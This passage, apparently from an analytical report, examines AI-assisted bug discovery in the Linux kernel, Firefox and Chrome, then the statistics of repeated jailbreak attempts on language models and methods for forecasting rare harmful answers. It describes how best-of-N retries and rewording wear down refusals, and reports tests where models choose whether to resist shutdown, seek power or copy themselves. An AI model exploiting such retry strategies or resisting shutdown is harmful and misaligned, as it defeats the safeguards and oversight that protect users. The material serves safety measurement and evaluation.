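Limits on repair capacity would have the opposite effect. Because Beale counts completed fixes, a backlog of reports would hide some discoveries and make the multiplier too low. The signs of strain so far are mixed. The median time from writing a fix to accepting it rose only from 4.8 days to 5.2. Among fixes to old code, the share with a recorded review fell from 54% to 49%, and the share with a recorded test fell from 12% to 7%. Smaller projects have less spare capacity. In May 2026, *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026) reported that the data-transfer program curl had a record twelve confirmed vulnerabilities awaiting publication halfway through a release cycle, and that its maintainers already had all the work they could handle.

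Limited capacity may also explain why fixes less than a month old attracted fewer follow-ups per fix in 2026. That rate halved because the number of these quick follow-ups stayed at about 30 a month while the number of fixes doubled or tripled. The new fixes may have been better, or the people who check recent work may have been able to find only about 30 problems a month, however much there was to check. If they were overstretched, the missing follow-ups should appear over the next year or two.

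Exponential growth, linear growth and a curve that levels off all fit the 2026 data about equally well, but they give multipliers of about 25, 8 and 5 respectively by the end of 2027. If the multiplier does level off, the cause will again be unclear, because the tools may have found all the faults they can or maintainers may be unable to repair them any faster.

### The size of a fix

Beale found no stable power law in the sizes of 18,000 CVE fixes. For fixes of up to 300 lines, the fitted tail exponent is 1.3 when the fit starts at 20 lines and 1.6 when it starts at 40. A lognormal fits most of the data well, but it predicts only 13 fixes of more than 300 lines, and there were 25. The median fix changes seven lines, whether the bug is a few months old or more than four years old.

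The number of follow-ups to a fix grows roughly as a power of the fix's size, with an exponent of 0.7, so a fix ten times as large has about five times as many. The very largest fixes have fewer than this predicts. Like counts of bugs per file, fix sizes don't measure how often a fault causes failures.

### Firefox and Chrome

Data from web browsers can help check the kernel data, because browser makers know which tools found many of the bugs. Firefox's developers fixed 17 to 31 security bugs a month in 2025, according to figures Willison took from a chart by Mozilla, the browser's maker. They fixed 61 in February 2026, 76 in March and 423 in April. The April figure was about 20 times the 2025 monthly average.

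Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes 271 of April's fixes to a single effort using that Anthropic model. Mozilla's figures for the rest imply that its AI system found roughly 345 of the 423 bugs fixed that month, or about four in five. These included bugs 15 and 20 years old, and one in code that researchers inside and outside Mozilla had fuzzed extensively. This evidence is more direct than the kernel's voluntary tags, and it leaves little doubt that a new way of searching caused most of the jump. But Mozilla doesn't publish discovery rates by age of code, so its data can't be used to test the one-over-age law.

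Google had a similar experience with Chrome. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes an AI system that found a bug more than 13 years old, and reports that versions 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined. The pace then appeared to slow. SecurityWeek's *Google AI Uncovers 13-Year-Old Chrome Flaw Amid Record Patching Pace* reports 370 security fixes in a late July release, and Google (2026) listed 327 for version 152 in August.

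Google's tools may have begun to run out of bugs they can find. But Google was also moving to more frequent releases, which would put fewer fixes in each one even if the company found bugs as fast as before. To separate the two explanations, Google could run the same model repeatedly on one frozen version of Chrome, with the same computing budget each time, and count the new bugs from each run. If the count fell but a different model then found many more bugs, the decline would have been due to the first model's limits rather than Chrome's safety.

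## Repeated attempts to jailbreak language models

A jailbreak is an attempt that gets a language model to give a harmful answer it should refuse. Researchers can make thousands of attempts against an unchanging model and record every result, so they know the exact number of trials, unlike people who count kernel bugs. Their experiments show that a model that refuses a harmful request the first time will often answer it eventually.

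### The attack success rate

Experimenters usually begin with a fixed list of harmful prompts. On each attempt, an attack program submits some version of a prompt, the model answers, and a grader, usually another language model, decides whether the answer is harmful. A prompt counts as broken after its first success. If one attempt on a given prompt succeeds with probability p, the attack success rate after N attempts is

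ASR@N = the average over prompts of 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2025) made up to 10,000 attempts per prompt in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. Their success rate reached 89% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 78% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It rose with the number of attempts in a power-law-like way over several orders of magnitude, and models that accept images or sound showed the same pattern.

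"Power-law-like" here means that −ln(ASR@N) ≈ A · N^(−b). When nearly every prompt has been broken, −ln(ASR@N) is almost equal to the unbroken share, so b is the prompt exponent. The two differ more at lower success rates. When 55% of prompts have been broken, for example, −ln(ASR@N) is 0.60 and the unbroken share is 0.45.

Schaeffer and colleagues fitted this formula to the text results for 159 prompts from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. The table lists the fitted exponents and the success rates the curves imply.

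| Model | Prompt exponent b | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.49 | 2.6% | 69% | 96% |
| Claude Opus | 0.45 | 7.2% | 72% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 0.40 | 2.6% | 55% | 91% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.31 | 3.2% | 44% | 82% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.30 | 0.2% | 22% | 69% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.26 | 0.2% | 14% | 55% |

At the end, the curves give 91% for GPT-4o and 82% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, slightly higher than the 89% and 78% that Hughes and colleagues measured.

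With an exponent of 0.3, every tenfold rise in the number of attempts halves the share of prompts that remain unbroken, because 10^(−0.3) is almost exactly one half. If 40% are unbroken after 100 attempts, 20% will be unbroken after 1,000 and 10% after 10,000. The attacker's returns diminish quickly, but automated attempts take little effort.

### From single prompts to the average

The power law appears only in the average over prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues found that for each individual prompt, the chance that every attempt had failed fell exponentially as the number of attempts grew. This was true of all six models in the table and of Llama 3 8B.

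After N attempts with each prompt, the prompts that have not yet jailbroken the model are mostly those with less than about a 1/N chance of succeeding per attempt. If only half as many prompts have a chance below a tenth of that threshold, making ten times as many attempts will halve the share of prompts that have never succeeded.

The Beta distribution makes this exact. It is a standard description of how a probability varies from case to case, and its density is

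f(p) = p^(b−1) · (1 − p)^(c−1) / B(b, c),

where b and c are positive and B(b, c) is the constant that makes the total probability 1. If b is less than 1, the density rises without limit as p approaches zero, so many prompts are almost impossible to break. To find the unbroken share, multiply the density by (1 − p)^N and integrate. The extra factor only changes the power of (1 − p) from c − 1 to c + N − 1, so the integral is another constant of the same kind:

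unbroken share = B(b, c + N) / B(b, c) = [Γ(b + c) / Γ(c)] · [Γ(c + N) / Γ(b + c + N)],

where Γ is the gamma function. For large N, the second bracket approaches N^(−b), which leaves

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(b + c) / Γ(c)] · N^(−b).

The parameter b alone determines how fast the unbroken share falls, while c affects only its level. This formula underlies SABER, a forecasting method that Feng, Liu and colleagues published in January 2026 in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They calculate that the approximation is accurate to about one percentage point from 20 attempts on, for b below 1 and c below 2.

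### Three models with the same single-attempt rate

Trying each prompt once measures only the average of p, which reveals little about the results of later attempts. The table compares three hypothetical models, each with an average success rate of 1% on the first attempt. In the first model, every prompt has exactly a 1% chance of success. In the other two, the chance varies between prompts, following Beta distributions with the same average.

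| Attempts per prompt | Every prompt at 1% | b = 1, c = 99 | b = 0.1, c = 9.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% | 7% |
| 100 | 63% | 50% | 22% |
| 1,000 | more than 99.99% | 91% | 37% |
| 10,000 | practically 100% | 99% | 50% |

After 1,000 attempts per prompt, the attacker has succeeded on nearly every prompt with the first model but only 37% with the third. For about a third of the prompts, an attempt on the third model has less than a one-in-a-million chance of success. Succeeding on 90% of the prompts with that model would take about 94 billion attempts per prompt.

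The long tail here consists of prompts that resist attack, so at a given average a smaller b favors the defender. Feng and colleagues mistakenly state in one passage that risk grows rapidly when the exponent is small, but the table and their own formula for the number of attempts needed to reach a target both show the opposite. However, a small b makes it harder for a developer to find every prompt that can fail, because the remaining ones take so long to break.

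The shape of the distribution matters only when attackers retry the same prompt. Feng and colleagues also consider attempts that each use a new random prompt. The chance of at least one success in N such attempts is 1 − (1 − m)^N, where m is the average of p. Like the zero-failure bound, this chance depends only on the total rate. With m at 1%, it is 63% after 100 attempts for all three models.

### Forecasting 1,000 attempts from 100

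To forecast the success rate at a large N, a tester has to estimate b from a smaller number of attempts, n. The obvious method, which takes each prompt's observed share of successes as its true p and calculates 1 − (1 − p)^N, tends to give too low a forecast because it assumes that a prompt with no successes so far will never succeed. By the zero-failure bound, a prompt that has failed 100 times could still have a success chance of up to 3% per attempt, and many such prompts will succeed before the thousandth attempt.

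SABER instead fits a Beta distribution directly to the counts. For a prompt with k successes in n attempts, the probability of that result is proportional to

B(b + k, c + n − k) / B(b, c),

and the fitting program chooses the b and c that make the results for all the prompts together most probable. The forecast that worked best then starts from the success rate measured at n:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) · (n/N)^b.

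The factor (n/N)^b is roughly the chance that a prompt unbroken after n attempts will still be unbroken after N. With b = 1, it gives Littlewood and Strigini's rule that a system that has not yet failed has an even chance of running as long again without failing. With b = 0.3, an unbroken prompt has an 81% chance of still being unbroken after twice as many attempts. A prompt that has already resisted many attempts is probably one that is hard to break.

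Feng and colleagues tested the method on HarmBench with all twelve combinations of three published attack methods, two models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini) and two graders. They collected 10,000 attempts per prompt, then used the method on a random 100 of them to forecast the success rate after 1,000 attempts. Its average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the twelve listed errors average 1.66.) With only ten attempts per prompt, the method forecast a success rate of 93.05% after 50 attempts for one combination, and the true rate was 93.3%.

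The errors look larger when measured against the number of prompts that remain unbroken. In the worst case, SABER forecast an attack success rate of 82.5% and the true rate was 88.6%, so it predicted about one and a half times as many unbroken prompts as there were. Nine of the twelve forecasts were too low, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the method tends to understate the risk. A developer who uses it should therefore add a margin to its forecasts.

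It can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs. In three examples, it used data from 200 attempts per prompt to estimate how many attempts would break 95% of prompts. The estimates were 466, 382 and 197, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223, so the largest error was about 19%.

Testers with a limited budget should usually add prompts before they add attempts per prompt. In a simulation with 10,000 total attempts, Feng and colleagues estimated b most precisely with about ten attempts on each of 1,000 prompts. On real data, however, halving the number of prompts from 159 to 80 raised the average error only from 1.7 to 2.1 percentage points.

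### The exponent depends on the attack and the grader

The same model can have very different exponents. The next table shows Feng and colleagues' results for GPT-4.1 mini with one of the graders. The single-attempt rates are the averages of the fitted distributions, and the last column gives the measured results.

| Attack method | Fitted b | Success on a single attempt | Success after 1,000 attempts |
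|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.16 | 27% | 75% |
| Second | 0.37 | 15% | 93% |
| Third | 0.99 | 20% | 99.97% |

The first method has the highest success rate on a single attempt but the lowest after 1,000 attempts. The second overtakes it after only 15. A developer who ranked attacks by their single-attempt success would prepare for the wrong one if attackers can try many times.

The results also depend on the grader. For the third method, the exponent was 0.99 with one grader and 0.72 with the other. For one combination of attack and model, the success rate after 1,000 attempts was 98% with the first grader and 88% with the second.

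Feng and colleagues stress that the exponent also depends on the list of prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that benchmarks may show a convenient spread of difficulty because their designers avoid making all the prompts too easy or too hard. They add that researchers may pay more attention to results that follow a neat curve. Neither explanation is a reason to expect the same exponent for real attackers' requests.

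The Beta distribution passed Feng and colleagues' goodness-of-fit tests in nine of the twelve combinations, with exponents from 0.15 to 1.44. This is only moderate support, because tests on 159 prompts can't detect small departures from the distribution. An imperfect fit may not matter much for forecasting, since the method remained fairly accurate even in the three combinations that failed.

### Extrapolating beyond the data

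Forecasts from 100 attempts to 1,000 extrapolate by only a factor of ten. Attackers with automated tools may make far more attempts, and small errors in the exponent b then cause larger relative errors in the forecast. Suppose that 40% of prompts are unbroken after 100 attempts and that b is between 0.25 and 0.35. Between 18% and 22% will be unbroken after 1,000 attempts, and between 1.6% and 4% after a million.

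The exponent may change as the number of attempts grows. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, point out that the true curve may be a sum of two power laws, with the steeper one dominating at first. For example, if the share of prompts still unbroken after N attempts is 0.9 · N^(−0.5) + 0.1 · N^(−0.1), a straight line on logarithmic axes from 1 to 100 attempts has a slope of about −0.41 and predicts that 0.4% of prompts will survive a million attempts. The true share is 2.6%, about seven times as many.

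Kazdan and colleagues also criticise the usual way of fitting the line. The success rates at different N come from the same attempts, so their errors are correlated, and some rates are much more precise than others. Ordinary regression doesn't account for either problem. They instead fit a Beta distribution to the counts, as SABER did three months later, and use a rule that concentrates new attempts on the hardest prompts. Those prompts determine the curve at large N, where it makes little difference whether an easy prompt succeeds on 25% or 75% of attempts.

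Some prompts may never break, for instance because a filter blocks the topic. If a fraction u of prompts is unbreakable, the success rate levels off at 1 − u instead of approaching 100%. This can be hard to see in a short experiment. For the first attack method in the table, the fitted curve rises from 65% after 100 attempts to about 75% after 1,000, and it predicts 92% after a million. A model in which 20% of prompts are unbreakable and the rest follow an exponent of about 0.5 would match the first two figures equally well, but its success rate would never exceed 80%.

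If every prompt has at least some minimum chance of succeeding on each attempt, the share that has not yet succeeded eventually falls exponentially instead, as it did for Llama 3 8B. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) found that some attacks change this decline from polynomial to exponential in weaker models, but that a stronger model kept the slower polynomial decline.

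### Grader errors and attackers who learn

A grader that occasionally mistakes a harmless answer for a harmful one has a negligible effect on a test with one attempt per prompt, but it can produce most of the reported jailbreaks in a test with many. Suppose the grader makes this mistake once in 1,000 answers, independently each time. It will then report a jailbreak for about 63% of unbreakable prompts after 1,000 attempts on each, and for nearly all of them after 10,000.

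Missing harmful answers distorts the results much less than flagging harmless ones. If the grader misses half of the harmful answers at random, the effect is the same as halving the number of attempts. With b = 0.3, this raises the share of unbroken prompts by 23%, for example from 20% to about 25%. Researchers who can check only some answers by hand should therefore start with prompts that have only one or two apparent successes in thousands of attempts.

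The formulas also assume that attempts are independent and that each prompt's chance of success, p, stays constant. A provider can break these assumptions by suspending accounts after repeated harmful requests, which would reduce the number of attempts an attacker gets. Attackers can also break them by learning from earlier failures. If p rises from one attempt to the next as a result, a forecast based on a constant p will overstate the model's safety. Kazdan and colleagues exclude such attacks from their analysis.

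Prompts are not independent either. An attack discovered on one prompt may work on a hundred more, as the most serious attacks do, so the share of prompts not yet jailbroken could drop suddenly after a long period of slow progress.

### How long experts need

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, employs experts to look for "universal jailbreaks". Xander Davies of the Institute explains in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, that these are recipes that consistently get accurate, harmful information out of a model across the many exchanges that a harmful project requires, so a single toxic answer does not count. A universal jailbreak therefore exposes a fault that can make the model fail on many prompts.

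In December 2025, Davies reported that the time needed to find a jailbreak had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months for some models. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a similar figure for certain categories of harmful request, a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart. The British government's announcement of the report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours between model generations. The Institute still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

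The improvement was uneven. According to Davies, jailbreaks for biological misuse took 5 hours while those for other harmful content took 10 minutes, and models with downloadable weights were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. More capable models were not much more resistant, with capability accounting for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies attributes the gains to deliberate engineering of safeguards.

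More recent tests measure the cost in money. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions to measure the cost of reliably jailbreaking them into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for less than $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testing. For the latter two, the results give only a lower limit on the cost, much as a test without failures gives only an upper limit on a failure rate.

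These results are good evidence that some safeguards have become much harder to defeat, but they provide almost no information about a distribution, partly because search times depend on chance. If search times are exponentially distributed and each figure comes from a single search, a jailbreak found after 7 hours is compatible with a true average of anywhere from 2 to 280 hours. One found after 10 minutes is compatible with an average of up to 6.6 hours. The 95% interval for the improvement would then run from 1.1-fold to 1,600-fold. Repeated searches or less variable search times would narrow that interval.

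The time to the first discovery also depends only on the combined rate at which experts find all the weaknesses. Suppose one model has a single weakness that takes an expert an average of 7 hours to find, and another has 700 weaknesses that take an average of 4,900 hours each. An expert would need an average of 7 hours to find the first weakness in either model. Repairing that weakness would make the first model secure, but would lengthen the next search in the second by an average of only 36 seconds.

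To tell the two apart, testers would have to repair or rule out each weakness they find, then time the search for the next. They could also compare the weaknesses found by independent teams. If two teams each found ten and eight were the same, few of the easier ones would be left to find, whereas if none were the same, there would probably be many more.

Bounty programmes for jailbreaks could supply many search times at once if they record the hours of everyone who takes part. If 100 people each search for 10 hours or until they succeed, and five succeed after an average of 5 hours, the group spends 975 hours searching, or 195 hours per success. Counting only the successful searches would suggest that a jailbreak takes 5 hours. Even complete records would mix differences between weaknesses with differences between people, since a specialist may find in minutes what most participants would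 never find.

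## Forecasting the rarest harmful answers in a large deployment

Jailbreak experiments repeat a fixed list of prompts many times, but a deployed chatbot receives mostly new prompts and usually answers each one once. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a behaviour with a one-in-a-million chance per message would occur about 2,500 times a day, yet a test of 1,000 messages would almost certainly miss it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, proposed a way to forecast such behaviour from a small test.

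### Elicitation probability and three risks

A test with one answer per prompt shows only whether that answer was harmful. The forecast instead uses each prompt's elicitation probability p, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt with a p of 1 in 10,000 will usually look safe in such a test, even though it would produce the behaviour about once in every 10,000 answers. Testers can estimate p by sampling many answers. If the behaviour is a particular sentence, they can calculate p directly from the probabilities the model assigns to successive words.

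Jones and colleagues forecast three risks for a deployment of n prompts:

- The worst prompt: the largest of the n elicitation probabilities.
- The share of prompts above a threshold, such as those that work more than half the time.
- The chance of any harmful answer when the model answers each prompt once, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

All three forecasts come from one curve. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one prompt in n exceeds. Q(n) itself is the forecast for the worst prompt. The share of prompts above 50% is 1/n, where n is the value at which Q(n) equals 50%. To estimate the chance of any harmful answer, the tester simulates random draws of prompts, using measured probabilities for the common ones and forecast probabilities for the rarest.

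### A line through the ten highest scores

The tester first converts each elicitation probability into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

Scores can take any value, and each converts to a probability between 0 and 1, so extrapolating a score never produces a probability above 100%. A probability of one in a million gives a score of −2.63, one in 10,000 gives −2.22, and one half gives 0.37.

The tester then ranks the scores and keeps the ten highest. With 1,000 test prompts, the highest score stands for roughly the top 1 in 1,000 prompts, the next for the top 2 in 1,000, and so on. An ordinary least-squares fit through these ten points gives a straight line,

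ln(share of prompts scoring above ψ) = c − kψ.

Setting the share to 1/n and solving for the score gives ψ = (ln n + c)/k. Undoing the conversion then gives

−ln Q(n) = e^(−c/k) · n^(−1/k).

The negative logarithm of the worst probability therefore falls as a power of the number of prompts. The forecast concerns the few prompts most likely to succeed, so this power law differs from the one with the prompt exponent b, which describes the prompts that resist longest.

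Suppose the top 1-in-100 prompt has an elicitation probability of one in a million and the top 1-in-1,000 prompt has one of 1 in 10,000. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 13.8 and 9.2, so a tenfold increase in prompts multiplies the negative logarithm by two-thirds. At that rate, it will be 6.1 at 10,000 prompts and 4.1 at 100,000, which correspond to elicitation probabilities of about 0.2% and 1.7% for the worst prompt.

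Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives a reason to expect a straight line. The distribution of the largest of many independent values tends towards one of three types, and for the Gumbel type, the logarithm of the tail probability is nearly straight. Jones and colleagues also argue by analogy with the training of language models, in which errors fall as a power of the computing used, but that analogy is loose. The theory supports a straight line only near the data. For example, a normal distribution belongs to the Gumbel type, but the logarithm of its tail probability keeps curving, so a fitted line becomes less accurate the further it extends beyond the data.

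The table shows how much this matters in the example. The values in the last column come from a curve that passes through the same two points as the line, under the assumption that −ln p is lognormally distributed, which makes the scores normal.

| Prompts in the deployment | Worst probability, straight line | Worst probability, lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | 0.7% |
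| 1 million | 6.5% | 2.2% |
| 1 billion | 45% | 14% |

The two forecasts differ by a factor of about three even at a billion prompts. Chance variation in the ten scores matters more. The slope of a line through ten ranked points has a standard error of roughly 45%. If the scores rose 45% faster than in the example, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be 6% instead of 1.7%, and if they rose 45% slower, it would be 0.3%.

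If the straight line holds throughout, the average elicitation probability in the example is about 1.3 in a million. The chance of at least one harmful answer is 1.3% for 10,000 prompts, 12% for 100,000 and 74% for a million. More than 90% of this risk comes from the most dangerous 1 in 1,000 prompts, and half comes from the most dangerous 1 in 22,000, which a test of 1,000 prompts would probably not include. From 1,000 harmless answers alone, the tester could conclude only that the average is below 0.3%. The forecast is over 2,000 times lower, partly because elicitation probabilities contain more information than single answers, and partly because the tester assumes that the line continues.

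Ten points are far too few to check that assumption. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) studied the tail index, which is zero for an exponential tail and positive for a power law. Detecting a difference of 0.1 between two models' indices takes about 1,570 tail values from each model. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model seemed to raise its index by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference shrank to 0.009.

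Zhou also found that the measurement scale can create a heavy tail. A toxicity classifier scored the answers of four models between 0 and 1, and on that scale the tails looked like power laws with an index of about 1. After Zhou converted the scores to log-odds, which have no upper limit, the index was between −0.18 and 0, which is close to an exponential tail. The forecast assumes this shape, although Zhou measured the toxicity of single answers rather than elicitation probabilities.

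### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude tuned only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts designed to extract harmful information. The researchers calculated the probability that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models would reply with one particular harmful sentence. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst prompt in deployments of 10,000 to 90,000.

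For comparison, they fitted a lognormal to −ln p, using the mean and standard deviation of all the test scores. The table gives each method's average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten. It also covers a second set of tests, on misaligned choices.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sentences: worst prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Harmful sentences: share above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
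| Harmful sentences: chance of any (1,000 test prompts) | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: worst prompt | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: share above a threshold | 1.05 | 4.10 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, which is large for a safety estimate. With 1,000 test prompts, the error fell to about 1.3, or a factor of 20. The errors also varied widely. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten. If the 1.7 average covers the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

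The line's forecasts for the worst prompt were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the lognormal. An unbiased method would be too low half the time, so the line was biased toward overestimates, which are the safer kind of error. The lognormal was fitted to all the scores, so ordinary prompts largely determined its shape. It might have done much better if fitted only to the tail, so its poor results don't show that the tail isn't lognormal.

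Measuring the probability of one sentence is also a narrow measure of harm, since a model can give the same information in many different words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 prompts and checked whether a key term appeared anywhere in each answer. Their forecasts for the worst prompt were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of 1.5. Assuming that deployment would contain nothing worse than the worst test prompt gave an error of 0.47, a factor of three. This experiment is the most realistic of theirs, but its deployments had at most 10,000 prompts.

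The tests on misaligned choices used ordinary instructions instead of attempts to extract dangerous information. Claude 3.5 Sonnet received about 100,000 different system prompts, the standing instructions that set up a chatbot for a job such as sales or medical advice. It then answered two-option questions, such as whether to resist or accept a temporary shutdown. The 107 questions covered whether the model would seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. The elicitation probability was the model's chance of choosing the misaligned option.

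The errors for the worst system prompt are very small partly because some cases were easy to forecast, as a test prompt had already made the misaligned choice more likely than not. Without those cases, the average error rose to 0.19 for the line and 0.28 for the lognormal. The line was too low in 24% of forecasts on individual questions. When Jones and colleagues averaged over sets of ten questions, the two methods were about equally accurate. They caution that a model's answers to such questions may not match its behaviour in open-ended work.

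The forecasts can also help testers decide how to search for harmful prompts. Jones and colleagues used them to predict whether testers with a fixed budget would find a worse prompt by having a cheap model write many prompts or an expensive one write few. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the option that was more often better. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

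### An independent test on real prompts

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the forecast of the worst prompt's failure probability on WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They used 85,601 prompts labelled toxic in the collection and eleven open-weight models with between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. A failure was an answer that started with an offensive word. For every model, the forecast from 44 test prompts was too low at some deployment sizes. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was furthest off, the true probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast.

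This is a serious failure, but the test didn't exactly replicate the work of Jones and colleagues, who never used fewer than 100 test prompts. The ten highest of 44 scores are nearly a quarter of the sample, so they hardly represent the tail. Schwarzer and Niekum's other results were more mixed. For the smallest Qwen3 model and a similar set of prompts, more data didn't steadily improve the forecast, which was too low on average with 1,000 test prompts, nearly right with 5,000 and too high with 25,000.

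According to their analysis, the forecast can be too high or too low. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a 1-in-1,000 event, but the probability of a score that high, averaged on a logarithmic scale, is closer to 1 in 1,800. This makes the fitted line too steep and the forecast too high, which probably explains much of the overestimation Jones and colleagues found. The forecast will also be too high if the tail is lighter than exponential, and too low if it is heavier.

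A more dangerous error occurs when the test misses a rare kind of prompt. Schwarzer and Niekum show this with a game in which a model has to keep a password secret. Only 0.32% of the prompts were attacks that a computer had optimised against the model. A test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. No method of fitting the line can correct for this, because the ordinary prompts carry little information about the optimised ones.

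Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. In the password game, this cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold and also made leaks much less likely. In their first attempt on real toxic prompts, the models they checked replied mostly with asterisks. A gentler version of the training left the model answering normally and cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2. A model trained this way could improve its score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its answer. They checked for this in the password game and found no leaks in the trained models' sampled answers.

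### Estimating rare answers with fewer samples

The forecast needs accurate elicitation probabilities, and measuring small ones by ordinary sampling takes many samples. If a model answers a prompt harmfully once in 10,000 times, 500 samples have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of samples needed by using importance sampling, a standard statistical method for rare events. They sample from an altered version of the model that refuses less often, then correct the estimate for the alteration.

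For each sampled answer x, let P(x) be its probability under the original model and U(x) its probability under the altered one. Each harmful answer counts as P(x)/U(x), each harmless answer counts as zero, and the estimate is the average over all the samples:

estimated p = (1/M) · Σ P(x)/U(x), summed over the harmful answers among M samples.

The estimate is unbiased because the altered model produces each harmful answer x with probability U(x), so x contributes U(x) · P(x)/U(x) = P(x) on average. Summing over all harmful answers gives p. This requires the altered model to be able to produce every harmful answer that the original could, and mixing in some of the original model's behaviour ensures that it can.

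Suppose a tenth of the altered model's answers are harmful, and the original model is 1,000 times less likely to give each of them. Of 500 samples from the altered model, about 50 will be harmful, so the estimated rate of harmful answers for the original is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. Sampling the original directly would require more than 500,000 answers for the same precision.

The measured reduction in samples is much smaller. Angell and colleagues matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, using 313 harmful requests and five models with up to about 14 billion parameters. The weights P(x)/U(x) vary widely, and the altered model gives many harmful answers that the original would almost never give. If a few answers account for most of the total weight, most individual estimates can be too low even though the method is unbiased.

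Angell and colleagues took their reference values from 10,000 direct samples per request and left out requests for which none of those samples was harmful. The comparison therefore supports the method only down to probabilities of about one in 10,000. They also list estimates as low as 5 in a trillion, which are too low to check by direct sampling. The grader's mistakes also limit the comparison because they affect both methods.

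As in the jailbreak experiments, repeated sampling led the model to answer more requests harmfully, even though these requests used no jailbreak. Llama 3.1 8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but the model answered 74% of them harmfully at least once in 10,000 samples.

Pernice and Aranguri later proposed an alternative in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*. They blend a model with a less safe version in varying proportions, measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request, and extrapolate to the original model. On Qwen 3 4B, this needed up to 30 times fewer samples than direct sampling and did better than importance sampling. However, they tested how well the method separates requests the model sometimes complies with from those it never complied with in 100,000 tries, not how accurately it estimates probabilities. Their version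 of importance sampling also lacked the tuning that Angell and colleagues found important, so the comparison doesn't show that blending is better than Angell's method.

Liu and colleagues sample only from the original model. Their program pauses partway through a batch of answers, copies the unfinished ones that seem likely to become harmful, and drops some of the others. It divides a copied answer's weight among the copies, so the final estimate remains unbiased. For example, an answer with weight 0.01 might become ten copies with weight 0.001 each. Like importance sampling, the method requires access to the model's internal workings.

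Testers could use better estimates of p directly in the forecast of Jones and colleagues, as both Angell and colleagues and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggest. With 500 samples for each of 1,000 prompts, the test would take 500,000 answers. Since the line uses only the ten highest scores, testers could stop sampling early on prompts that are clearly safer. They would have to use fresh samples to re-estimate p for the ten prompts they select, because some prompts reach the top ten through overestimates, which would make the forecast too high.

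### When deployment prompts differ from test prompts

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and leave the effect of differences to later work. Angell and colleagues' results suggest that even small differences matter. They had another model, Grok 3, rewrite each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways without trying to make them more effective. Rewording alone often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. With 100 direct samples per request, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and to 61% of their most dangerous rewordings.

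Angell and colleagues also used 30% of the rewordings to predict the highest probability of a harmful answer among the rest, with good results. They describe the rest as unseen, but each request had 25 versions, which were split at random, so almost every request had versions in both groups. The experiment therefore shows that the method can predict the effect of new wordings, but doesn't test whether it can predict the effect of new requests.

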